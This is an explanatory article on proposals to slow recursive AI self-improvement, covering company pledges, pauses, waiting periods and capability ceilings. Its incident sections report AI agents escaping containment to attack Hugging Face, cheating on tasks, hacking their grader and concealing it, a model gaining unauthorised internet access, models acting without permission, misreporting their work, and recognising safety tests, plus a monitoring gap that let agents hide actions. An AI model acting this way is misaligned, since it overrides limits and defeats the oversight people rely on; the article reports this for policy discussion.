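# Proposals to deliberately pace or halt an intelligence explosion

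## What an intelligence explosion is, and what it would mean to slow one

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability, driven by AI systems that improve AI. The most capable models now come from a handful of frontier developers, which are all companies today but may in future include state projects. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, use their current models to help build the next ones. Since the summer of 2026, company heads, researchers and politicians have argued in public about whether and how to deliberately slow that process. Some think slowing it would make matters worse.

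### Good's argument and the feedback loop

The argument goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, wrote in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People now cite the passage mostly as a warning, but the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on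 building an ultraintelligent machine early.

Most of the later dispute concerns what this short argument leaves out. It gives a reason to expect that a clever enough machine could find improvements, but no reason to expect it to find them quickly, and it doesn't address whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", addressed that gap in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He treats the explosion as a question about returns on investment, asking how much more intelligence a system gains when it uses its added intelligence to improve itself further.

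In a present-day laboratory, the loop works roughly as follows. Researchers think of a change to how a model learns, write the code, test it in small experiments and use the results to decide what to try next. The changes that work go into a large training run, which produces a stronger model. The researchers then use that model for the same tasks. It writes code faster than its predecessor and needs less supervision, and in time it may also choose better experiments. The next round of research takes less time or achieves more and produces a still stronger model, and the researchers hand over a larger share of the work.

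The blogger Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, divides the inputs to AI progress into computing power ("compute"), data and research work, and observes that AI help directly speeds up only the research work. A thousand AI assistants still share the same chips for their experiments, and they find the easy ideas first. If ideas get harder to find faster than the models get better at finding them, the developer speeds up for a while and then the pace settles. If the models improve faster than ideas get harder to find, each generation arrives sooner than the one before, which is an intelligence explosion.

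Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, is partial while people still direct the work and full when a system builds its successor with no human involvement. Many writers don't specify which form they mean, and so misunderstand one another. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for the full form and says "We are not there yet". Three months later, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. He meant the partial form, so the two statements are compatible.

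Partial automation matters for risk too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in May and objected that the company had overlooked the possibility of research speeding up substantially, and adding to the danger, well before it was fully automated.

### How far AI research runs on AI today

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. According to the news site The Decoder, Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents arrived, though the company thinks this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI's agents do about three days of work for every day a human researcher works, according to Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High"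 for AI self-improvement on its own risk scale, the first of its externally released models to reach that level, according to the model's safety documentation, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi.

Outsiders could do little to check such numbers until Anthropic let METR examine its internal data for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR's researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. They guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of it, mostly by assisting human researchers, with little fully autonomous work so far.

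*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR concedes that its measure favours tasks with easily checked answers and that the baseline years may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the newest internal model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treats as very weak evidence. Anthropic also redacted most of the material that METR had found most informative, saying that it might speed up other developers. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4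 trillion. It looks fairly secure that some acceleration exists, but the 80 per cent figure is a guess that the public has to take largely on trust.

A doubling of pace is still far short of a loop that sustains itself. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculated in September that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to keep itself going, let alone run away. He wrote before METR's report, and one of his supporting points, that no acceleration was visible, has since weakened. Another, that research has diminishing returns, has held up better. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Linch also starts from diminishing returns but draws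 a more alarming inference, that if overall progress doubled although AI helps with only one of its inputs, AI must have multiplied the research work by far more than two.

The data so far fit either one large boost from good coding tools or the first stretch of an explosion, since both would produce a doubling. Whether the pace doubles again would distinguish them. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress within twelve months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it has little confidence in its current view. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described METR's position as close to his own view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself, but that the pace could still increase.

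### Pacing, halts, speed limits and ceilings

People who call for a slowdown may have different rules in mind. Pacing means slowing capability gains, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. A halt stops specified training or research for a time or until a condition is met. A speed limit restricts how fast capability may rise, for example by requiring a waiting period between models. A capability ceiling is a level of capability that developers may not pass until they have met some condition.

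Suppose a developer finished Model A in January and is ready to train Model B in May. Model A can do a week of research on its own, and small trial runs suggest that Model B will be able to do a month of it.

- Under a halt that took effect in April, training does not start. It makes no difference whether Model B would have been dangerous.
- Under a speed limit of twelve months between generations, the developer waits until the following January and may then train Model B, whatever it can do.
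- Under a ceiling at two weeks of unaided research, the developer may at once train a weaker model that stays below the line. Model B has to wait for the condition, which might be a safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough. That could take six weeks or ten years.
- Under pacing as Amodei describes it, the developer may go ahead with Model B, but on a schedule that leaves adequate time for alignment (making the system pursue what its developers and users intend) and for outside evaluators to confirm the result.

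Pacing is an aim, and the other rules can serve it or go beyond it. For example, a ceiling that rises a little every year limits how fast developers can advance, while one fixed at the level of today's best model stops the leading developer from advancing at all.

The rules also go wrong in different ways. A speed limit delays Model B by eight months even if it is harmless, and then allows it even if it is dangerous. A ceiling with a safety condition avoids both errors if the tests are good. Rodriguez likes the idea but doubts that they are, because OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in safety tests was weak evidence that it was safe.

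### Why the proposals aim at AI research

None of these rules restrict existing AI systems. Rodriguez observes that if governments stopped work on anything more powerful tomorrow, people would go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do now. A slowdown of this sort does give up future gains, which may be very large.

The argument for targeting research in particular is that the acceleration starts there. Testing a model and fixing its faults takes time, and developers have less time to do this for each generation if generations arrive faster. Amodei fears that unchecked self-improvement will outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems they build.

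Automated research also changes how far a developer falls behind when it pauses. If OpenAI stops for a month today, Rodriguez reasons, its competitors gain about a month. But if a competitor's models could do all of the research, with thousands of copies working around the clock, the competitor might make several months' worth of progress in that month. Its lead (the time a follower would need to reach its present capability) would keep growing until OpenAI resumed work. Nobody has observed this, and it depends on the loop being strong. If this is right, developers will find a slowdown harder to accept with each step towards full automation, which is a reason to settle the rules early.

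A rule for frontier research would also have the practical advantage of binding very few organisations. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) does not expect self-improvement to lead to a fast takeoff (a rapid shift from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it), but does see two or perhaps three laboratories consolidating their hold on the best models and on the resources to build the next ones.

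The boundary of "AI research" is less clear than this suggests. The coding assistants that speed up work at Anthropic are similar to the ones it sells to other programmers, and Lorica asks what would count as AI-driven self-improvement under a regulation. A post on the economics blog Noahpinion suggests that the debate over an explosion may be the wrong one to have. AI that improves quickly because of more chips and money could also become dangerous, and a rule that weakened only the feedback loop would not prevent this.

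### From the 2023 letter to the Hugging Face incident

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The leading developers did not stop. Amodei now thinks the idea made little sense at the time because nobody could have said how to use the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His company was one of those that would have had to stop, and his objection considers only laboratory research, though legislators and diplomats could also have used the time.

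By June 2026 Anthropic had moved some way towards the letter's view. Scientific American reported that the company now wanted there to be a way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development if society and alignment research fell behind. An incident in July changed minds more widely. Without being told to, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of their contained environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes agents that organised themselves to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed their misbehaviour. According to Amodei, they also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance.

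The attack injured no one and did little economic damage, so its influence rests on extrapolation. Amodei says that a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe, and he worries that one able to take over the entire internet might be 6 to 12 months away. This is one person's forecast, but the attack also gave the public a concrete case of a leading developer losing control of its own system. The 2023 letter had no such case to cite. Martin names two other causes of the change in mood: evidence that people had tried to use Claude for research that could aid bioweapons, and the fact that far more people now use AI and can see how capable it is.

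In September, "pacing the frontier", the name of an open letter and the theme of Amodei's essay, became the industry's term for a deliberate slowdown. According to Martin, the heads of OpenAI, Google's AI work and xAI agreed with the essay within a day. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and President Donald Trump did not agree, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's findings in November led several forecasters to expect full automation of AI research sooner. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause, not just pacing, until alignment and security are in much better shape, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

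### Five positions

Some developers would make the decision themselves, promising to slow down or stop when their models reach a stated danger point. A company that does this alone may fall behind its competitors, so others want common speed limits or capability ceilings for all the leading developers. Advocates of a treaty think these limits would still allow too much, and want states to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, along with the self-improving systems that might produce it. Others would end the race by having developers that have fallen behind stop and assist the leader, or merge with it into a single project. Opponents of all these proposals argue that slowing down is the more dangerous choice because it may give the lead to whichever company or state cares least about safety.

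## Developers that promise to slow or stop on their own

A frontier developer can slow down without waiting for a law, a treaty or its competitors' consent. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that researchers could easily take decades to understand the risks well enough to write detailed rules. He wanted companies to publish rough "if-then" commitments in the meantime (if a model can do X, we will do Y) and to improve them as they improve their products. The first versions would be vague and poorly justified, but companies would find the flaws when they had to apply the commitments.

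A pledge may also change what other companies do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top" and gives an example from recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so.

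There is some evidence that voluntary safety frameworks spread. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, is highly critical of what later became of the policy, but credits it with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act then brought the idea into state law. It is harder to establish whether companies will keep the commitments in these frameworks when doing so requires sacrifice.

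### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels for AI self-improvement. At the lower level, High, which GPT-6.2 Astra reached in November 2026, the company only has to meet a security standard. At the upper level, Critical, which it equates with fully automated AI research, it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It makes the same promise for Critical abilities in cyberattack and in biological and chemical weapons. This amounts to a capability ceiling that OpenAI can lift on its own. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leaders may reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

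Under one clause, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The clause does not mention the halt, but because the halt lasts until the safeguards are adequate, a lower standard could presumably end it sooner.

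*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on an online forum, objects that the Critical level would come too late, that nobody can measure it and that the promise contains a loophole. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to revise the framework before any model reached a Critical level, so the version that would govern a halt might differ from the one the public has read.

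In August 2026 OpenAI announced a rewrite. By late September it had argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. It was still working on a framework to codify this. In a statement about automated research, OpenAI also promised to slow or stop work on any system it cannot sufficiently safeguard. That promise covers more than the Critical threshold does, but it sets no threshold of its own, and OpenAI alone decides when it applies.

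Google DeepMind's counterpart is its Frontier Safety Framework. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the core of all such frameworks is that the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and does not release one that looks too risky until it has adequate mitigations. OpenAI's halt goes further because it also covers development. This matters because an intelligence explosion could take place inside a company that released nothing. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that early in 2026 both Google DeepMind's chief executive and Amodei suggested it was impossible for one company to hold back alone without input from regulators.

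### How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed

Anthropic's policy originally contained the plainest promise of the three. According to Semafor, the company committed to stop training any model whose abilities crossed a set threshold, unless it was sure the model was safe.

The company had already changed a smaller promise before it came due. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level, and the tests that would give warning of it, by the time it had a model at the third level. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections. Obsolete found that by then its policy gave capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

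Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would not stop developing a model that it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. One executive told TIME, in an interview quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The remaining promise therefore applies mainly while Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. OpenAI's competitor clause also makes its restraint depend on what other companies do, but with more conditions.

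Anthropic has replaced the old trigger with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals, and a Risk Report on the dangers of its models, published every three to six months. Its chief executive and board, among others, can veto big advances in capability. thezvi calls this "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change the contents at any time and outsiders have to trust it. He also argues that people had made important decisions based on the old promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust each other's promises later.

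Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made those promises, argued for the change. He now thinks that specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. This is fairly close to his 2024 article, which suggested judging companies by how often they revise their frameworks and whether they list and resolve the open questions. Anthropic does reasonably well by that standard. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves old goals with their wording, target dates and outcomes. In October 2026 the company completed one of them, an automated way of finding holes in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, which was due in January 2027. But under this standard, a company gets credit for revising its framework whether it strengthens its promise to stop or deletes it.

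### OpenAI's pauses

The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 was the first real test of these promises. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then gradually resumed the work. Some experts told Fortune (2026) that the company might already have passed its Critical threshold for cyberattack, the point at which it had promised to halt.

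On 7 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a newer model that had played no part in the attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that teams would have to pause for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements.

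Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model two days later.

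Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. If "halt further development" meant that work on such a model would stop, OpenAI did not keep it. But the halt lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI was writing new requirements throughout August, so it could argue that it had met the condition before it made the classification. Because both readings are possible, outsiders have little to hold the company to. Still, the measures did place a burden on OpenAI, which estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored models use when they run.

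The September pause was shorter and broader. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a misconfiguration in the network's address system to gain limited internet access, which it used to query a public chatbot, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report based on OpenAI's account. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

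OpenAI used its 11-day pause in training to set teams of agents to work on breaking out of its research environments. According to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the flaws. This is the best example so far of a pause used for work that could not easily have waited, since the same flaws would otherwise have been present during training.

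The public learned of the restart three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports on a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, which both evaluate AI safety. The two organisations had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

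OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it more often continued tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomed the decision and noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described it as part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presented the same decision as an example of pacing.

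Both accounts may be accurate, but withholding a defective product does not show that a company would withhold a good one. OpenAI intended to train further models from the same base, and it had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. Users waited longer for a new model, but the research behind it continued.

### Anthropic's pauses and the 14-day wait

Anthropic's first pause also followed incidents. Nolan (2026) reported at the start of September, in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the company had stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks. In one of the incidents that led to the decision, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions while Anthropic was testing it without its normal cyber safeguards. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing new product features. Each team had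 to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). An exit condition like this is more informative than a fixed number of weeks, although Anthropic both wrote the criteria and decided when the teams had met them.

No incident prompted Anthropic's measures of late November. Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, and he said he would extend it if safety and security had not progressed enough by then. The company had already transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was now transferring more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It also built restricted computing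 clusters for its most sensitive models, postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of one. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks may overstate how much capability Anthropic loses. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* notes that smaller research projects are continuing. If those projects find better training methods before January, the delayed run can use them, and the model will be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November. The transfer of staff may slow the company more than the training delay, since it takes people away from research.

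The other November measure directly addresses recursive self-improvement. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to develop later models, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. This gives its researchers time to examine the model before it influences its successors.

If a new model arrives every four months, Anthropic's two-week wait takes up about 12 per cent of the time that model is the best available, and the company's older models can continue the same research meanwhile. The wait therefore slows research only slightly, and it is less than a quarter as long as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. It is more useful as an inspection period, provided two weeks is long enough to find a fault that the model may be concealing. It is also the first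 rule by which a leading developer has restricted its own use of a finished model for AI research, and none of Anthropic's earlier promises required it to adopt one.

### The dispute over sincerity

Almost everything the public knows about these pauses comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI announced the two-week pause in August after it had ended, and Anthropic disclosed its own only after several weeks. Outsiders could not tell how many chips stood idle, or whether the company had merely moved the work to a different team. Both companies have promised to admit embedded evaluators, but thezvi finds that in practice the evaluators get less than the "employee-like access" they were offered, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property.

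He values the companies' written reports but similarly thinks a developer could easily game them. Anthropic, he points out, already has one safety framework written to satisfy California's law and a separate policy that it actually follows. The objection applies even to Amodei's most sweeping promise, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would reach that conclusion, and the people who would have to reach it have built a business on the belief that AI can be built safely.

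Anthropic's financial interests also raise doubts about its motives. When the company called in June for governments to have the power to block dangerous AI, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted renewed accusations that it wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. Its stock-market flotation in November gave these accusations more force. On the eve of the flotation, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), Anthropic said it had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the Future of Life Institute published a statement condemning the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

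Anthropic's flotation raised $81 billion, the most on record. Times Leader's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei announced the delay in pretraining days later, and that the shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day. The rise suggests that investors did not regard the delay as a serious loss, though they may have been reacting to other news, and one day's trading cannot show why Anthropic delayed. In September, thezvi had remarked that Anthropic could hold back its strongest models for a while because it had a clear edge over OpenAI. A delay that suits a company's commercial position still gives its safety researchers extra weeks, but it is poor evidence of what the company would do if it were behind or if its share price fell.

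Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. He admits that the strategy has a tension, because a company has the most influence on others' practices when it leads, but leading also speeds up the field. thezvi answers that a company that races to set an example encourages others to race too, and that by Amodei's own account it could set the example from second place.

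In its defence, OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", though it gives no figure. It also says that it increasingly has to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep to comparable standards. To make comparison easier, it has published the record of its models' perplexity (a measure of how well they predict text), which it considers commercially sensitive.

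Neither company claims that pledges are enough. Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. In a June report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI likewise argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards.

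## Shared speed limits and capability ceilings for all leading developers

Leading developers would each lose much less under a rule that slowed all of them than by slowing down alone, and AI could keep improving at a pace that safety work can match. The idea dates back to at least 2023, when OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* listed several ways to coordinate the leading projects. One was an agreement, backed by a new international body, to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. OpenAI did not specify the rate. It wanted to exempt companies and open-source projects whose models stayed below a high capability threshold.

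### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warned that automated AI research might push capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

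The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, this made the letter easy to sign. Someone who thinks a slowdown is premature, or who doubts the worst predictions, can still want a slowdown to be possible.

The letter had 1,224 signatures within about a day and 1,386 by mid-September. In an early count that thezvi quotes, 546 signatories worked at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google DeepMind, or roughly 10, 3 and 2 per cent of each company's staff. Many of the most senior people signed, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. xAI was notably absent. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

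The signatories agree on less than the shared text suggests. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compares the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wants coordination to slow it down. His colleague Dean Ball does not know whether slowing down will ever be necessary, but thinks having no plan for it would be negligent. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Sutskever thinks the effort can work only if it is international, and warns that a bad implementation could make things worse.

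### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In his September essay, Amodei went further than the letter and said companies should slow down now. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators access close to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify that the other complied.

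A company can take only the first of these steps alone. Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Neither man accepted a specific limit on his company's progress.

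Anthropic had already argued in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that it was no longer enough for companies to publish their safety practices, and that governments needed a larger role. In November Amodei outlined a US law for companies at or near the frontier. It has five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and the Spanish-language site Diario TI both describe in detail:

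- Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models for dangers such as cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. The authorities could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
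- Independent evaluators would work inside every frontier company, much as supervisors do inside some banks.
- Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
- The authorities could block the training or deployment of models above set capability thresholds if safety and security had not improved to match.

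Federal law would set a minimum, and states could go further in most areas. Companies that obeyed the federal law would still be liable for harm they caused by not taking reasonable care.

Of the five, only the waiting period would delay a model even if nobody had found a fault in it. The other four would let a developer with good evidence of safety proceed immediately.

### How much a waiting period would slow research

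Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, believes Amodei is the first head of a frontier company to propose a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares the wait this limit would impose to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

Suppose a developer completes a new generation of models every four months, or three a year. If all work on the next generation stopped during the wait, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about seven months, or about 1.7 generations a year. A 60-day wait would allow two a year, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would allow about 2.7.

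The real effect would be smaller, because capability research could continue with the previous model, as it can during Anthropic's own wait. Say that research with the previous model goes at a fraction *r* of the speed that the new one would make possible. A wait of *w* months then costs the developer *w* × (1 − *r*) months, and the cycle takes 4 + *w* × (1 − *r*) months. The number of generations a year would be:

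| Wait | All research stops (*r* = 0) | Previous model allows half the speed (*r* = 0.5) | Previous model allows 80 per cent of the speed (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

If the previous model is nearly as good, even the 90-day wait costs less than half a generation a year.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reached a similar result with a fuller calculation. They added the wait to a takeoff model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were short because research continued with a model that was only slightly behind. They conclude that the proposal would not provide the year or two that Amodei hopes for. The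 exact figures depend on one group's assumptions about takeoff, but the reasoning applies whenever successive models are close in ability.

The wait would slow progress more if each model were far better at research than the last, as Amodei fears. It would also limit how quickly improvements could build on one another. Each new model would have to wait 90 days before it could help build its successor, so at most about four such steps could follow one another in a year, or six under a 60-day wait. With no wait, a fully automated developer could in principle fit many steps into a few weeks. But the rule would not limit the size of any one step.

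The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts the waiting period but would start it only when the company releases the model to the public. As *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises his reasoning, users may trick a released model into doing harm, but using the model to build its successor is riskier. In his view, a company that does not trust its safeguards enough to release a model should not use it to build the next one.

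Patel also worries that companies will keep their best models to themselves. He cites a leaked letter in which the investment firm Situational Awareness estimates that Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year.

Patel's amendment would make the rule much stricter. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and under the amendment it could not use those models for capability research however long it waited. The drawback is that a company eager to start the waiting period would have a reason to release a model too soon. AdamYedidia supports the amendment but doubts that an uneventful public release would be strong evidence that the model was safe to use for research.

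### OpenAI's proposal for a ceiling

Hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They propose that AI developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree in advance on how much better their monitoring must be before each threshold.

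The thresholds resemble Amodei's fifth principle. The limit set relative to human capabilities rests on a further argument, that even a perfectly aligned system may be too far beyond human understanding for people to control. A developer could therefore have to stop even with an excellent safety case. OpenAI would let the limit rise as human capabilities grow and as confidence in safety techniques increases, but it thinks society should decide how far superintelligence should exceed people.

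Altman expects that question to become pressing soon, but not immediately. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he wrote that the immediate constraints on progress will be alignment and monitorability (how well people or tools can tell what a model is doing and why). He called the limit "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

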